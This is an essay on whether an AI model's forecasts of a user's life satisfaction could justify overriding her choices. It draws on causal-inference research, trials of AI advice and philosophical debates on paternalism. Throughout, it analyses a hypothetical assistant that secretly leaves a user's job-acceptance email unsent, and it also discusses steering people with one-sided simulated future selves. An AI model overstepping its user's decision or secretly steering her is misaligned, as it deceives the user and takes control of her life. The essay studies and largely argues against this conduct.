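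Testing a system's accuracy doesn't show whether acting on its predictions helps people. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that developers of automated decision systems usually test accuracy but not whether people benefit. They cite a study suggesting that Wisconsin's system for flagging pupils at risk of dropping out of school did little or nothing to help those pupils succeed.

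### An accurate forecast that can't guide a choice

Suppose four people are thinking of moving to another city. Moving would raise the wellbeing ratings of two of them by half a point and lower those of the other two by the same amount. A model predicts their usual ratings exactly from stable traits, such as their general health and cheerfulness, but it has no information about who would like the new city.

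| | Rating if they stay | Rating if they move | Effect of moving | Model's forecast for either city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 4 |
| Hugo | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Iris | 7 | 7.5 | +0.5 | 7 |
| Jonas | 8 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 8 |

If all four move, their ratings average 6. Guessing 6 for everyone would miss each rating by 1.5 points, for a total squared error of 4 × 1.5² = 9. The model misses each by half a point, for a total of 4 × 0.5² = 1, so its R² is 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89. Real models of life satisfaction achieve only about 0.30. Yet this model can't help any of the four choose between the cities, because it forecasts the same rating for each person in both.

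Real models probably have a milder form of this weakness, since they too rely mostly on lasting differences between people. Adding data on who moved and who stayed wouldn't necessarily fix it. People who take jobs abroad may be healthier or more adventurous than those who turn them down, and might have been more satisfied wherever they lived. A model could easily attribute a pre-existing difference to the move.

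*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital algorithm that made this kind of mistake. It predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to return to hospital. This was because doctors had more often sent them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. The prediction was accurate as long as doctors kept doing this, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed less care would have endangered those patients.

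### How trials estimate effects

Researchers can't observe the effect of a choice on one person, but they can estimate its average effect on a group by assigning the options at random. In a large trial, the people who get each option are alike on average in every other way, so a clear difference in their later wellbeing ratings must come from the option. To find out whom an option helps most, researchers make the same comparison within narrower groups, such as married women in their thirties. Statisticians call the average effect within such a group a conditional average treatment effect.

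These estimates are noisy because each one relies on only some of the participants. It is also a difference between two averages, both of which vary by chance. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and n people of the relevant kind get each option, then:

95% margin of error = 1.96 × 2 × √(2 ÷ n)

| People of that kind who get each option | Margin of error for the effect |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18 points either way |
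| 100 | 0.55 points either way |
| 10 | 1.75 points either way |

To estimate an effect to within a quarter of a point, researchers would need about 490 people of that kind for each option. The more closely they match Mara's circumstances, the fewer people they will find. Even a precise estimate would be an average. An average gain of half a point could mean that everyone gains half a point, or that half the people gain 2 points and the other half lose 1.

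Machine learning can search through many combinations of traits for people who respond differently, but some of the differences it finds will be due to chance. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, tested 17 such methods on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. They trained the methods on two-thirds of the patients in a trial and tested them on the rest.

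One of the simpler methods seemed to work well on the training data. Patients predicted to be harmed by aspirin did worse with it than without it, and those predicted to benefit did better with it. This pattern disappeared among the test patients. None of the 17 methods performed reliably on new patients, even those from the same trial. Aspirin may help most stroke patients by a similar small amount, which would leave little difference between patients to predict, but this was not apparent from the training results.

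Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, had more success with students at community colleges in New York. They analysed two experiments covering over 53,000 students, some of whom were randomly chosen to get texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%.

Athey and colleagues found that reminders did more for students who were already fairly likely to apply, so reminding only those least likely to apply would work very badly. If a college used a model of the reminders' effects to choose students, it could get about 75% of the total benefit by reminding only half of them. The most flexible estimates of these effects were noisy, and a simpler model worked better. It predicted how likely each student was to apply without a reminder, then used a simple formula to turn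 that likelihood into an estimated effect.

Researchers can therefore predict effects for some kinds of people, at least when they have tens of thousands of randomly assigned cases and learn the outcome within months. Mara's assistant has no comparable data on jobs abroad. Few people would let a researcher decide at random whether they emigrate, and the results would take years.

### Matching patients to treatments

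Doctors often choose between treatments that work for some patients and not for others, and many researchers have hoped that algorithms could predict which patients a treatment would help. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tested whether such predictions hold up in new settings. They used data on 1,513 patients from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Their algorithm could draw on 217 variables, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict whether each patient would be in remission after four weeks.

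They scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the algorithm's accuracy for patients who were in remission and its accuracy for those who were not. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Patients on whom they tested the algorithm | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The patients it had learned from | 0.72 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 |
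| Patients in one trial, after it had learned from the other four | 0.54 |

Researchers usually test a model on held-out patients from the same study, as in the second row. Here, that test overstated how well the algorithm would predict outcomes in other trials. When trained on one trial and tested on another, the algorithm beat chance in only three of 20 pairings.

Chekroud and colleagues suggest several explanations. The trials enrolled different kinds of patients, including teenagers, older adults and people having their first episode, although predictions failed even between the most similar trials. The data also left out patients' social circumstances, which earlier research had linked to recovery. Outcomes may also depend too much on how and where a trial takes place. If life satisfaction depends on context in the same way, an assistant that had learned from people who moved to Berlin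 might predict little about people who move to Singapore.

The algorithm also had an easier task than the assistant would. It predicted which patients would get better, but some of them would have got better on a placebo, so even accurate predictions would not have shown whom the drugs helped.

*A precision medicine trial of bupropion and sertraline for major depressive disorder* (2026) tested whether matching patients to one of two antidepressants improved their outcomes. Researchers first developed algorithms that used biological and behavioural markers to predict who would respond to each drug. The algorithms did well on the patients used to develop them, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.86. The researchers then gave some new patients the drug their markers favoured and others a drug their markers did not favour. The two groups' outcomes did not differ significantly.

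The markers did help predict who would improve. Among patients with favourable markers for both drugs, 71.4% responded to treatment, compared with 65.4% of those with favourable markers for one drug and 42.9% of those with none. The researchers describe this as a boost of 66.8% in the response rate, but they are comparing different kinds of patients, not different choices of drug. A doctor could use these markers to tell a patient how likely she was to improve, but they would be little help in choosing her drug. The trial may have missed a small benefit from matching, but it shows that the problem with Gita's and Hugo's forecasts also arises with real patients.

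### The dispute over acting on predicted outcomes

Wang and colleagues use examples like the asthma patients to argue against predictive optimisation, their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight especially consequential cases, including tools for screening job applicants, setting bail and flagging students who may drop out. They raised seven objections and found at least partial evidence for each in all eight cases. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show why a particular system is an exception.

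An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college might correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is leaving because she plans to move to another city, extra support is unlikely to keep her. A decision can also change the predicted outcome. If a court sets a higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, the higher bail can make reoffending more likely.

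Several of their other objections also apply to the assistant. It can't measure wellbeing directly, so it would forecast a rating instead, much as one of the eight tools predicts patients' healthcare costs in place of their medical needs. It would learn from people whose circumstances differ from Mara's. And if it acted on a forecast without explaining it, she would have no good way to contest the decision.

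Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist, and his colleagues have defended prediction for decisions in which cause and effect don't matter. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues respond that they found no real example in which a prediction alone was enough to identify the best action. Mara's decision differs from the umbrella example because the purpose of moving is to change what the assistant is forecasting.

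*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) gives a better reason to think that imperfect predictions can guide decisions. A model's estimate of an effect can be far too high or too low and still show which option is better, as with Omar's forecasts for the hospital and the bank.

They also argue that predicted outcomes sometimes guide decisions better than estimated effects, because outcomes are easier to predict. They used data on nearly 14 million users from an advertising platform to compare two ways of deciding who should see an advert. One model estimated how much the advert would raise each person's chance of buying. The other predicted only each person's chance of buying without seeing the advert, and worked at least as well.

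This shortcut works when outcomes and effects are correlated, for example when likely buyers are also the easiest to persuade. Without an experiment, it is hard to know whether they are. Sending reminders to the students least likely to apply for financial aid would have been a poor use of them, though it probably seemed sensible to many people.

The argument also works better for advertisers than for Mara. An advertiser chooses which of millions of people to target and loses little from each mistake. The assistant has to compare two options for one person, and a forecast that she will be at 6 in Singapore doesn't show whether she would be better off at home. The assistant only needs to predict which option is better, but the stroke and depression trials suggest that even this is hard when the effects are small.

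### Trials of AI advice

Researchers can also test directly whether people who get help from an AI system end up better off. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, most participants said they had followed GPT-4o's personal advice, but the trial found no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the estimated difference between the groups on a combined wellbeing score was −0.02 (uncertainty interval −0.07 to 0.04), so a large average benefit is unlikely. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group.

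An average effect of zero could hide large gains for some people and losses for others. Luettgau and colleagues looked for such losses and found that about 6% to 8% of participants had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up. The rates were similar whether people had discussed problems or hobbies, so there is no sign that the advice harmed a minority.

The researchers gave the model personal information about some participants, such as their age and their answers to questions about the problem. At the follow-up, these people reported slightly higher wellbeing than others who had received advice, though no higher than the hobby group. An assistant with years of someone's messages has far more information about them, and this result is a modest reason to think it might give better advice.

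People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this doesn't show that the advice worked. People weren't randomly assigned to follow it, and those who followed suggestions about their hobbies also improved more than those who didn't. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

The trial can't show much about an assistant like Mara's. It tested a single conversation with an older model, and newer ones may give better advice. Two or three weeks is too short to see the benefits of most career changes. The hobby group also received some advice, and their chat temporarily made them feel better, so we can't tell from the trial how people would have fared without any conversation. Most importantly, GPT-4o gave advice but did not have to predict how satisfied people would be with each of their options, so the result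 is no evidence about how accurate such predictions would be.

Trials of apps that people use repeatedly have had better results. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a trial of 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress. Half of them, chosen at random, got free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI chatbot with a mood diary and exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Over six months, the women with access scored 0.29 standard deviations better on an index of depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing. Among them, 50% had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the other women.

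The benefits lasted even though most women soon stopped using the app. Of the women offered it, 82% used it in the first week but only about 10% in the last. The women kept following its recommendations, such as better sleep routines, which may explain why the benefits lasted. They were also more likely to see a therapist, but the researchers calculate that this accounts for less than half of the improvement.

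In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an app called Flourish on 486 students at three American colleges. Its chatbot talks with users about their mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. After six weeks, students with the app rated their positive feelings 0.33 standard deviations higher than students on a waiting list did, and their sense of belonging had improved more. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression or anxiety.

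| Trial | Help offered | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation with GPT-4o | Chat about hobbies | No difference in wellbeing after two to three weeks |
| Angelucci and colleagues | An app for three or six months | No access for six months | Better mental health throughout |
| Cachia and colleagues | An app for six weeks | No access for six weeks | More positive feelings, no less depression or anxiety |

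The comparison groups probably explain part of the difference. In the two app trials, they got nothing in place of the app, so some of the benefit may have come from attention or from expecting to feel better. The Flourish result needs particular caution because two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and a third owns shares in it. Most of its gains also only narrowly reached statistical significance. The Mexican trial is stronger, and its researchers found little sign that women were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But it enrolled women who were already distressed and had more room to improve than most people.

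Angelucci and colleagues also asked economists and mental health experts to forecast the app's effect. The experts predicted an improvement of 0.13 standard deviations after three weeks and 0.12 after eight, less than half of the roughly 0.30 that the researchers measured after one and two months. They did not generally underestimate how much the women would use the app, so they seem to have underestimated how much using it would help. They were forecasting the average effect on nearly a thousand women, which should be easier to predict than the effect on any one of them. Cachia and colleagues found no significant differences in how well Flourish worked for different kinds of students, although a trial of that size could detect only large differences.

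None of these trials tested whether an assistant can tell which of two options would be better for a particular person. Researchers could test this by adapting the design of the depression trial. An assistant would pick an option for each of many undecided people, and a coin toss like Levitt's would then encourage each person to take either that option or the other one. If the assistant picked well, people encouraged to take its pick would later be more satisfied, on average, than people encouraged to take the other option.

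The trial would have to be very large. Levitt's coin toss changed what about 11% of people did on important decisions. If the assistant's pick were half a point better for these people on average, the two groups would differ by only 0.11 × 0.5 = 0.055 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, researchers would need about 10,000 people in each group just to reduce the margin of error to the size of that difference.

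## When a better forecast would justify overriding a choice

Even if researchers ran that trial and found that the assistant picked the better option more often than people did, someone would still have to decide whether this entitled it to leave Mara's email unsent. Some philosophers think no forecast could justify that, however good, while others think a good enough forecast could if enough of her wellbeing were at stake. For the second group, much depends on how many choices an assistant with a given advantage in accuracy would improve by overriding people, and how many it would make worse.

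### The case from predictable error

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly makes a bold case for overriding people's choices. She imagines someone about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She would tell him what it was, and grab his arm if he didn't believe her. She thinks it would be cruel to let him drink it out of respect for his decision. Conly argues that many ordinary choices are like this one, because nearly everyone makes reasoning errors that defeat their own goals, and thinking harder doesn't get rid of these errors.

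She would therefore ban cigarettes and trans fats, limit restaurant portions and personal debt, and make people save more. Conly thinks milder measures have failed. After decades of health warnings and price rises, about 20% of American adults still smoked when she was writing, although most of them probably wished they didn't. She also rejects nudges, because she thinks they manipulate people and still let them choose badly. Her only test for an intervention is whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the distress of people who lose a choice.

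The argument is much weaker for keeping Mara at home. Smoking gravely harms people with all sorts of tastes, and the evidence comes from very large populations. Mara's assistant has a forecast of a 1-point difference with a wide margin of error. Conly also wants an elected government to do the overriding, because she thinks it would be "chaotic and inefficient" for individuals to interfere in each other's lives. Voters know about a smoking ban and can repeal it, whereas Mara might never find out why her new employer had stopped writing to her.

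Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, argues that measures that apply to everyone can fail to help the people they are meant for. In research he cites, graphic warnings on sugary drinks had less effect on people with poor self-control than on others, and the average participant would have paid about $1 not to see them. As a more personal alternative to laws, Sunstein proposes AI "choice engines", which would ask people about their needs and recommend options. For pensions, a moderately paternalistic engine might require several extra clicks from anyone choosing a plan with high fees, while a highly paternalistic one might forbid all but the plan it rated best. He wants people to keep a great deal of freedom, but he calls freedom of choice "only a presumption", which large enough harms to a person's future self could outweigh.

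Most of his examples are purchases. A car that costs $800 more might save its owner $8,000 in fuel, and one study he cites found that buyers valued a dollar of future fuel costs at 16 to 39 cents. A choice engine could easily correct that by predicting fuel savings, which would be the same for anyone who drives the same distance. It wouldn't have to predict how happy the car would make anyone.

Sunstein himself doubts that AI can predict much about how an individual's life will go. In a 2023 lecture, published as the Blog of the APA's *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*, he praised an algorithm that, if used to decide which defendants to hold before trial, could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. But he added that algorithms which beat people across large populations still "do not know what will happen in individual cases". He described an experiment that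 split thousands of people into eight groups and let them download any of 48 unknown songs after seeing which ones earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded. Apart from the very best and worst songs, almost any song could be a hit in one group and a flop in another, depending on what the first few listeners liked. Mara's two years in Singapore might similarly depend on whom she met in her first month.

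In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), Sunstein blamed such failures on missing data, particularly about how people influence one another. His *Liberal AI* (2026) still argues that choice engines can respect people's autonomy and dignity while correcting their mistakes. The two positions are reasonably compatible if the engines recommend cars and pension plans, but his doubts are a strong argument against an engine that picks people's jobs or spouses.

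### What an outsider would have to know

Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, grant that people make systematic mistakes but deny that policymakers know enough to correct them. They build on the economist Friedrich Hayek's objection to socialist planning, that no planner can collect the knowledge an economy needs because it is scattered among millions of people. To improve someone's choices, a planner has to know what she really wants, how strong each of her biases is, how those biases interact, and what she is already doing about them.

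For example, a worker who tends to drink away his wages might take a different route home to avoid the bar. An outsider who saw only the weakness would try to correct a problem the worker had already solved. Similarly, Mara may know that she gets carried away by new plans and may already have lowered her forecast for Singapore to 8 to allow for this. If the assistant lowered it again because people tend to be too optimistic, the forecast could easily end up too low.

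It can also be hard to say what someone really wants. Suppose a woman can have $85 in one year or $100 in two. When both rewards are in the future, she discounts the later one by 10% for a year's delay, so she values the $100 at $90 and prefers to wait. When the earlier reward is available immediately, she discounts the later one by 20%, so a year later she values the $100 at only $80 and takes the $85. Advocates of paternalism usually treat the impatient choice as the mistake. Rizzo and Whitman reply that the inconsistency alone doesn't show which choice reflects her true preferences.

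They also cite a study by the economist Joel Waldfogel, in which people got 10% to 18% more value per dollar from things they bought for themselves than from gifts. Friends and relatives mostly chose worse than the person would have. This is only suggestive, since the purchases were mostly things like sweaters and CDs, and people may like a sweater more because they picked it. Partners, and possibly grandparents, chose about as well as the people themselves, so someone who knows a person very well may not be at a disadvantage.

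The objection is weaker for an assistant that has read Mara's messages for years, because such an assistant is more like a partner than a government department. Another reply, from the law review article *Expert Paternalism*, is that experts can make better decisions than laypeople even if they share some of the same biases. This is a fair point, because the assistant only has to be better than Mara, not perfect. But nobody has shown that it would be better at choosing between two lives for her, and some of the information it would need may be known only to her.

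Rizzo and Whitman conclude that a planner's superior theoretical knowledge can't help an individual directly "except by way of advice". On that view, the assistant could tell Mara what usually happens to people who move abroad, and she would judge how much of that applied to her.

### Whether a perfect forecast would give authority

One argument for letting people choose for themselves is that they know best what is good for them. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critique of Sunstein, points out that an AI system that knew better would remove that reason for their freedom.

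Followers of Immanuel Kant hold that people's freedom to choose doesn't depend on their knowing best. A person can set her own aims and decide how to pursue them, and others owe that capacity respect even when she uses it badly. Even a perfect forecast of Mara's satisfaction would therefore give the assistant no authority over her life. Similarly, a surgeon who is certain that an operation would help may not operate on a competent patient who refuses. *Against Paternalism*, a reply to Conly, likewise argues that respecting people means taking their rights and autonomy seriously, not only caring about their welfare. Kantians can still knock antifreeze out of the hand of someone who mistakes it for a sports drink, because he never chose to swallow poison. But if Mara has understood the forecast and still wants to go to Singapore, an assistant that stops her wrongs her, even if she is happier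 at home and later thanks it.

Welfarists, who judge actions by how well they make people's lives go, reply that respect of this kind can be heartless. If the assistant knew for certain that Mara would spend two years in despair, deferring to her choice would send her into misery for the sake of a principle. Conly holds that valuing people includes helping them achieve their goals, and that judging their abilities accurately is no insult. Most people already accept that they can't buy certain medicines without a prescription, however much they have read about them. Welfarists can also count losing control of one's life as a harm, because people hate it, but other harms can outweigh it. A Kantian who would let Mara suffer to any extent has to explain why her decision this week should count for more than the two years that would follow.

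No assistant has a perfect forecast, and with an imperfect one welfarists also have to count the people it would make worse off.

### What an advantage in accuracy buys

Suppose many people each have to choose between two options. Every person forecasts how much more satisfied they would be with one than with the other, and so does the assistant. Let r be the correlation between a forecaster's predicted differences and the true ones. If the forecasts are unbiased and all the differences follow a bell curve, then:

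chance of picking the better option = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

A forecaster with an r of 0 is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. An r of 0.3 raises that to about 60%, 0.5 to 67%, and 0.8 to only 80%.

Suppose people have an r of 0.3 and the assistant has an r of 0.5. These figures are invented, because no study has measured either of them for choices like Mara's, and the trials that tried to match patients to treatments suggest that 0.5 may be generous. Suppose too that, given which option is better, the assistant is no more likely to be wrong when the person is wrong. Out of 100 people:

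| | Person picks the better option | Person picks the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant picks the better option | 40 | 27 |
| Assistant picks the worse option | 20 | 13 |

They disagree in 47 cases, and the assistant is right in 27 of them, or about 57%. If it overruled all 47 people, 27 would end up with the better option and 20 with the worse one, a net gain of seven better choices per 100 people.

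In practice, the person and the assistant would probably share some errors, because the assistant learns a lot from what people tell it, so they would disagree less often. If they disagreed in 30 cases, the assistant would be right in about 62% of them. The net gain would still be seven, because it depends only on how often each is right overall.

The gain in life satisfaction would be small. Suppose the true differences between people's options have a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, compared with choosing at random:

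gain from following a forecast = 0.4 × r × standard deviation of the true differences

This gives 0.20 points for the assistant and 0.12 for people's own forecasts. Overruling everyone who disagreed would therefore raise average life satisfaction by 0.08 points, or about 0.2 points for each person overruled.

An assistant could do better by acting only when it forecasts a large difference. The table assumes that the assistant's forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that when it predicts a difference of 1 point, the true difference averages 1 point.

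| When the assistant overrules people who disagree | People overruled, out of 100 | How often it is right | Average gain per person overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 47 | 57% | 0.2 points |
| When it forecasts a difference of more than half a point | 14 | 73% | 0.5 points |
| When it forecasts a difference of more than 1 point | 2 | 87% | 0.9 points |

If the assistant overruled people only when the forecasts differed by at least half a point, it would keep most of the benefit while overruling less than a third as many people. Of the 14 people overruled, about ten would be better off and four worse off. When the forecasts differed by exactly 1 point, as they do for Mara, the assistant would be right a little over 80% of the time.

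That is the strongest case for overruling Mara, and it depends on the assistant knowing when its forecasts deserve confidence. An assistant that exaggerated differences would often predict large gaps where there were none. Gemini, a recent language model, may have a similar fault, since its estimates of life satisfaction varied more between people than they should have unless they were unusually accurate. The calculation also leaves out how sure Mara is. If people who feel certain tend to be right more often than people who are wavering, the assistant should be less willing to overrule her when she has no doubts.

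### What overruling costs

If losing the decision lowered people's life satisfaction by just 0.2 points, an assistant that overruled everyone who disagreed would cancel almost all of these gains. Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025) quotes Sunstein on why someone might reasonably prefer to decide for herself even if an algorithm would choose better. She may enjoy making decisions, learn from them, or want to be responsible for how her life goes.

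People who never act on their own forecasts can't find out where those forecasts go wrong. Conly is less worried about this because, following Aristotle, she thinks people get better at choosing by making good choices, even under guidance. That is plausible for a habit such as saving, whose benefits people can see, but much less so for someone whose assistant turns down jobs for her without telling her.

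The assistant would also learn less. If it stopped everyone it expected to be unhappy abroad from going, it would never find out which of them would have loved it there.

Overruling people could also make them less candid with the assistant. If that cut the accuracy of its forecasts from r = 0.5 to r = 0.3, it would be right in only half of its disagreements with them, and overruling them would no longer have any benefit.

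A widely used assistant could also push millions of people in the same wrong direction, whereas when people choose for themselves, some wrongly go abroad and others wrongly stay. Suppose half the people with job offers abroad would be better off going, but the assistant underrates moving by half a point. With the figures above, it would favour staying for 84% of them and pick the better option only about 60% of the time, no more often than the people themselves. Its developers might not notice the bias, because the people whose experience could have revealed it would mostly have stayed at home.

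### Telling the person instead

An assistant with a good forecast can show it to Mara, who can combine it with what she knows. Suppose her own forecast has an r of 0.3, the assistant's has an r of 0.5, and their errors are unrelated. The best combination of the two has an r of about 0.55 and picks the better option 68.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the assistant alone. Mara would therefore choose slightly better than the assistant if she weighed both forecasts well. The case for overruling her must also assume that informing her would fail.

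People often give advice too little weight or too much, so few would weigh the two forecasts perfectly. Informing them can still achieve a lot. Suppose three-quarters of the people who disagreed with the assistant followed its advice, about the share who reported following GPT-4o's, and that they were as likely as the rest to be mistaken. Informing people would then produce about five of the seven extra good choices per 100 people, and overruling those who didn't follow the advice would add fewer than two.

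The people who rejected the forecast would also differ from those who accepted it. Some would be stubborn, but others would know something the assistant didn't, such as that a close friend was moving to Singapore too. If the people who rejected the forecast were right half the time, overruling them would produce as many good choices as leaving them alone, and if they were right more often, it would produce fewer.

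Still, information sometimes fails. Sunstein cites a large study in which car buyers barely responded when vehicles' stated fuel economy was corrected. Conly adds that people can know a fact without taking it in. Motorcyclists who ride without a helmet usually know it is dangerous, but may never have vividly imagined life with a brain injury.

Conly has identified a real problem, but an assistant could use the same reasoning to dismiss any disagreement. If it treated Mara's refusal as proof that she hadn't taken in the forecast, nothing she said could count against the forecast. A better sign that information isn't enough is that someone accepts a forecast and still can't act on it, like a smoker who wants to quit. Mara would have this problem if she agreed that moving would make her miserable but kept accepting jobs in a panic about money. She could ask her assistant in advance to hold any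 acceptance for two days, much as the worker avoids the bar. The delay wouldn't be paternalistic, because she would have consented to it.

If Mara still plans to go because she thinks the forecast is wrong, or because she cares more about paying for her father's care, that doesn't mean informing her has failed.

An assistant can also steer people while appearing only to inform them. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were torn between two options, such as staying in a job or accepting an offer in another city. Some talked to an AI-generated version of themselves, 30 years older, with their aged face and a copy of their voice, that had supposedly lived with one of the options. People who met only one future self moved towards its option more often than a control group who imagined the future without an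 avatar. People who met a future self for each option changed their minds in both directions. When the system offered a third future based on an option it had generated, more people chose something new.

The researchers call these avatars simulations, not prophecies, and did not test whether the changes of mind left anyone better off. The avatars influenced people even though there was no evidence that the futures they described were likely. An assistant that let Mara talk only to a lonely older self who had moved to Singapore would be steering her, even if everything the avatar said was plausible. To inform her, the assistant would have to present both options with equal care and tell her how uncertain the difference between them was.

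### What developers tell their assistants to do

AI companies now publish rules for how their models should treat users' choices. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, including respect for a user's "right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If a user asks Claude to fix a bug in a way it disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to do it the user's way.

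Under the constitution, Claude should also give appropriate weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, but "without being paternalistic or dishonest". These rules would allow Claude to tell Mara about a worrying forecast but would then require it to send her acceptance. Secretly leaving the email unsent would be paternalistic and dishonest.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI told its models to generally follow user instructions that seemed to conflict with the user's broader goals, but to briefly note their concerns. It also told them not to steer users to pursue the models' own agenda, including by hiding relevant facts or emphasising them selectively.

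An assistant would therefore handle Mara's email in much the same way under either set of rules, which differ more in emphasis. The constitution says Claude should care about a user's long-term flourishing, and warns against paternalism in the same sentence. The Model Spec's rule against steering is more specific about methods. But it is less clear how that rule applies to an assistant that steers Mara for her own good, since her happiness is arguably not the assistant's own agenda.

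Neither company makes respect for a user's decision depend on how accurate its model's predictions are. Both companies are describing how they want their models to behave, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend.
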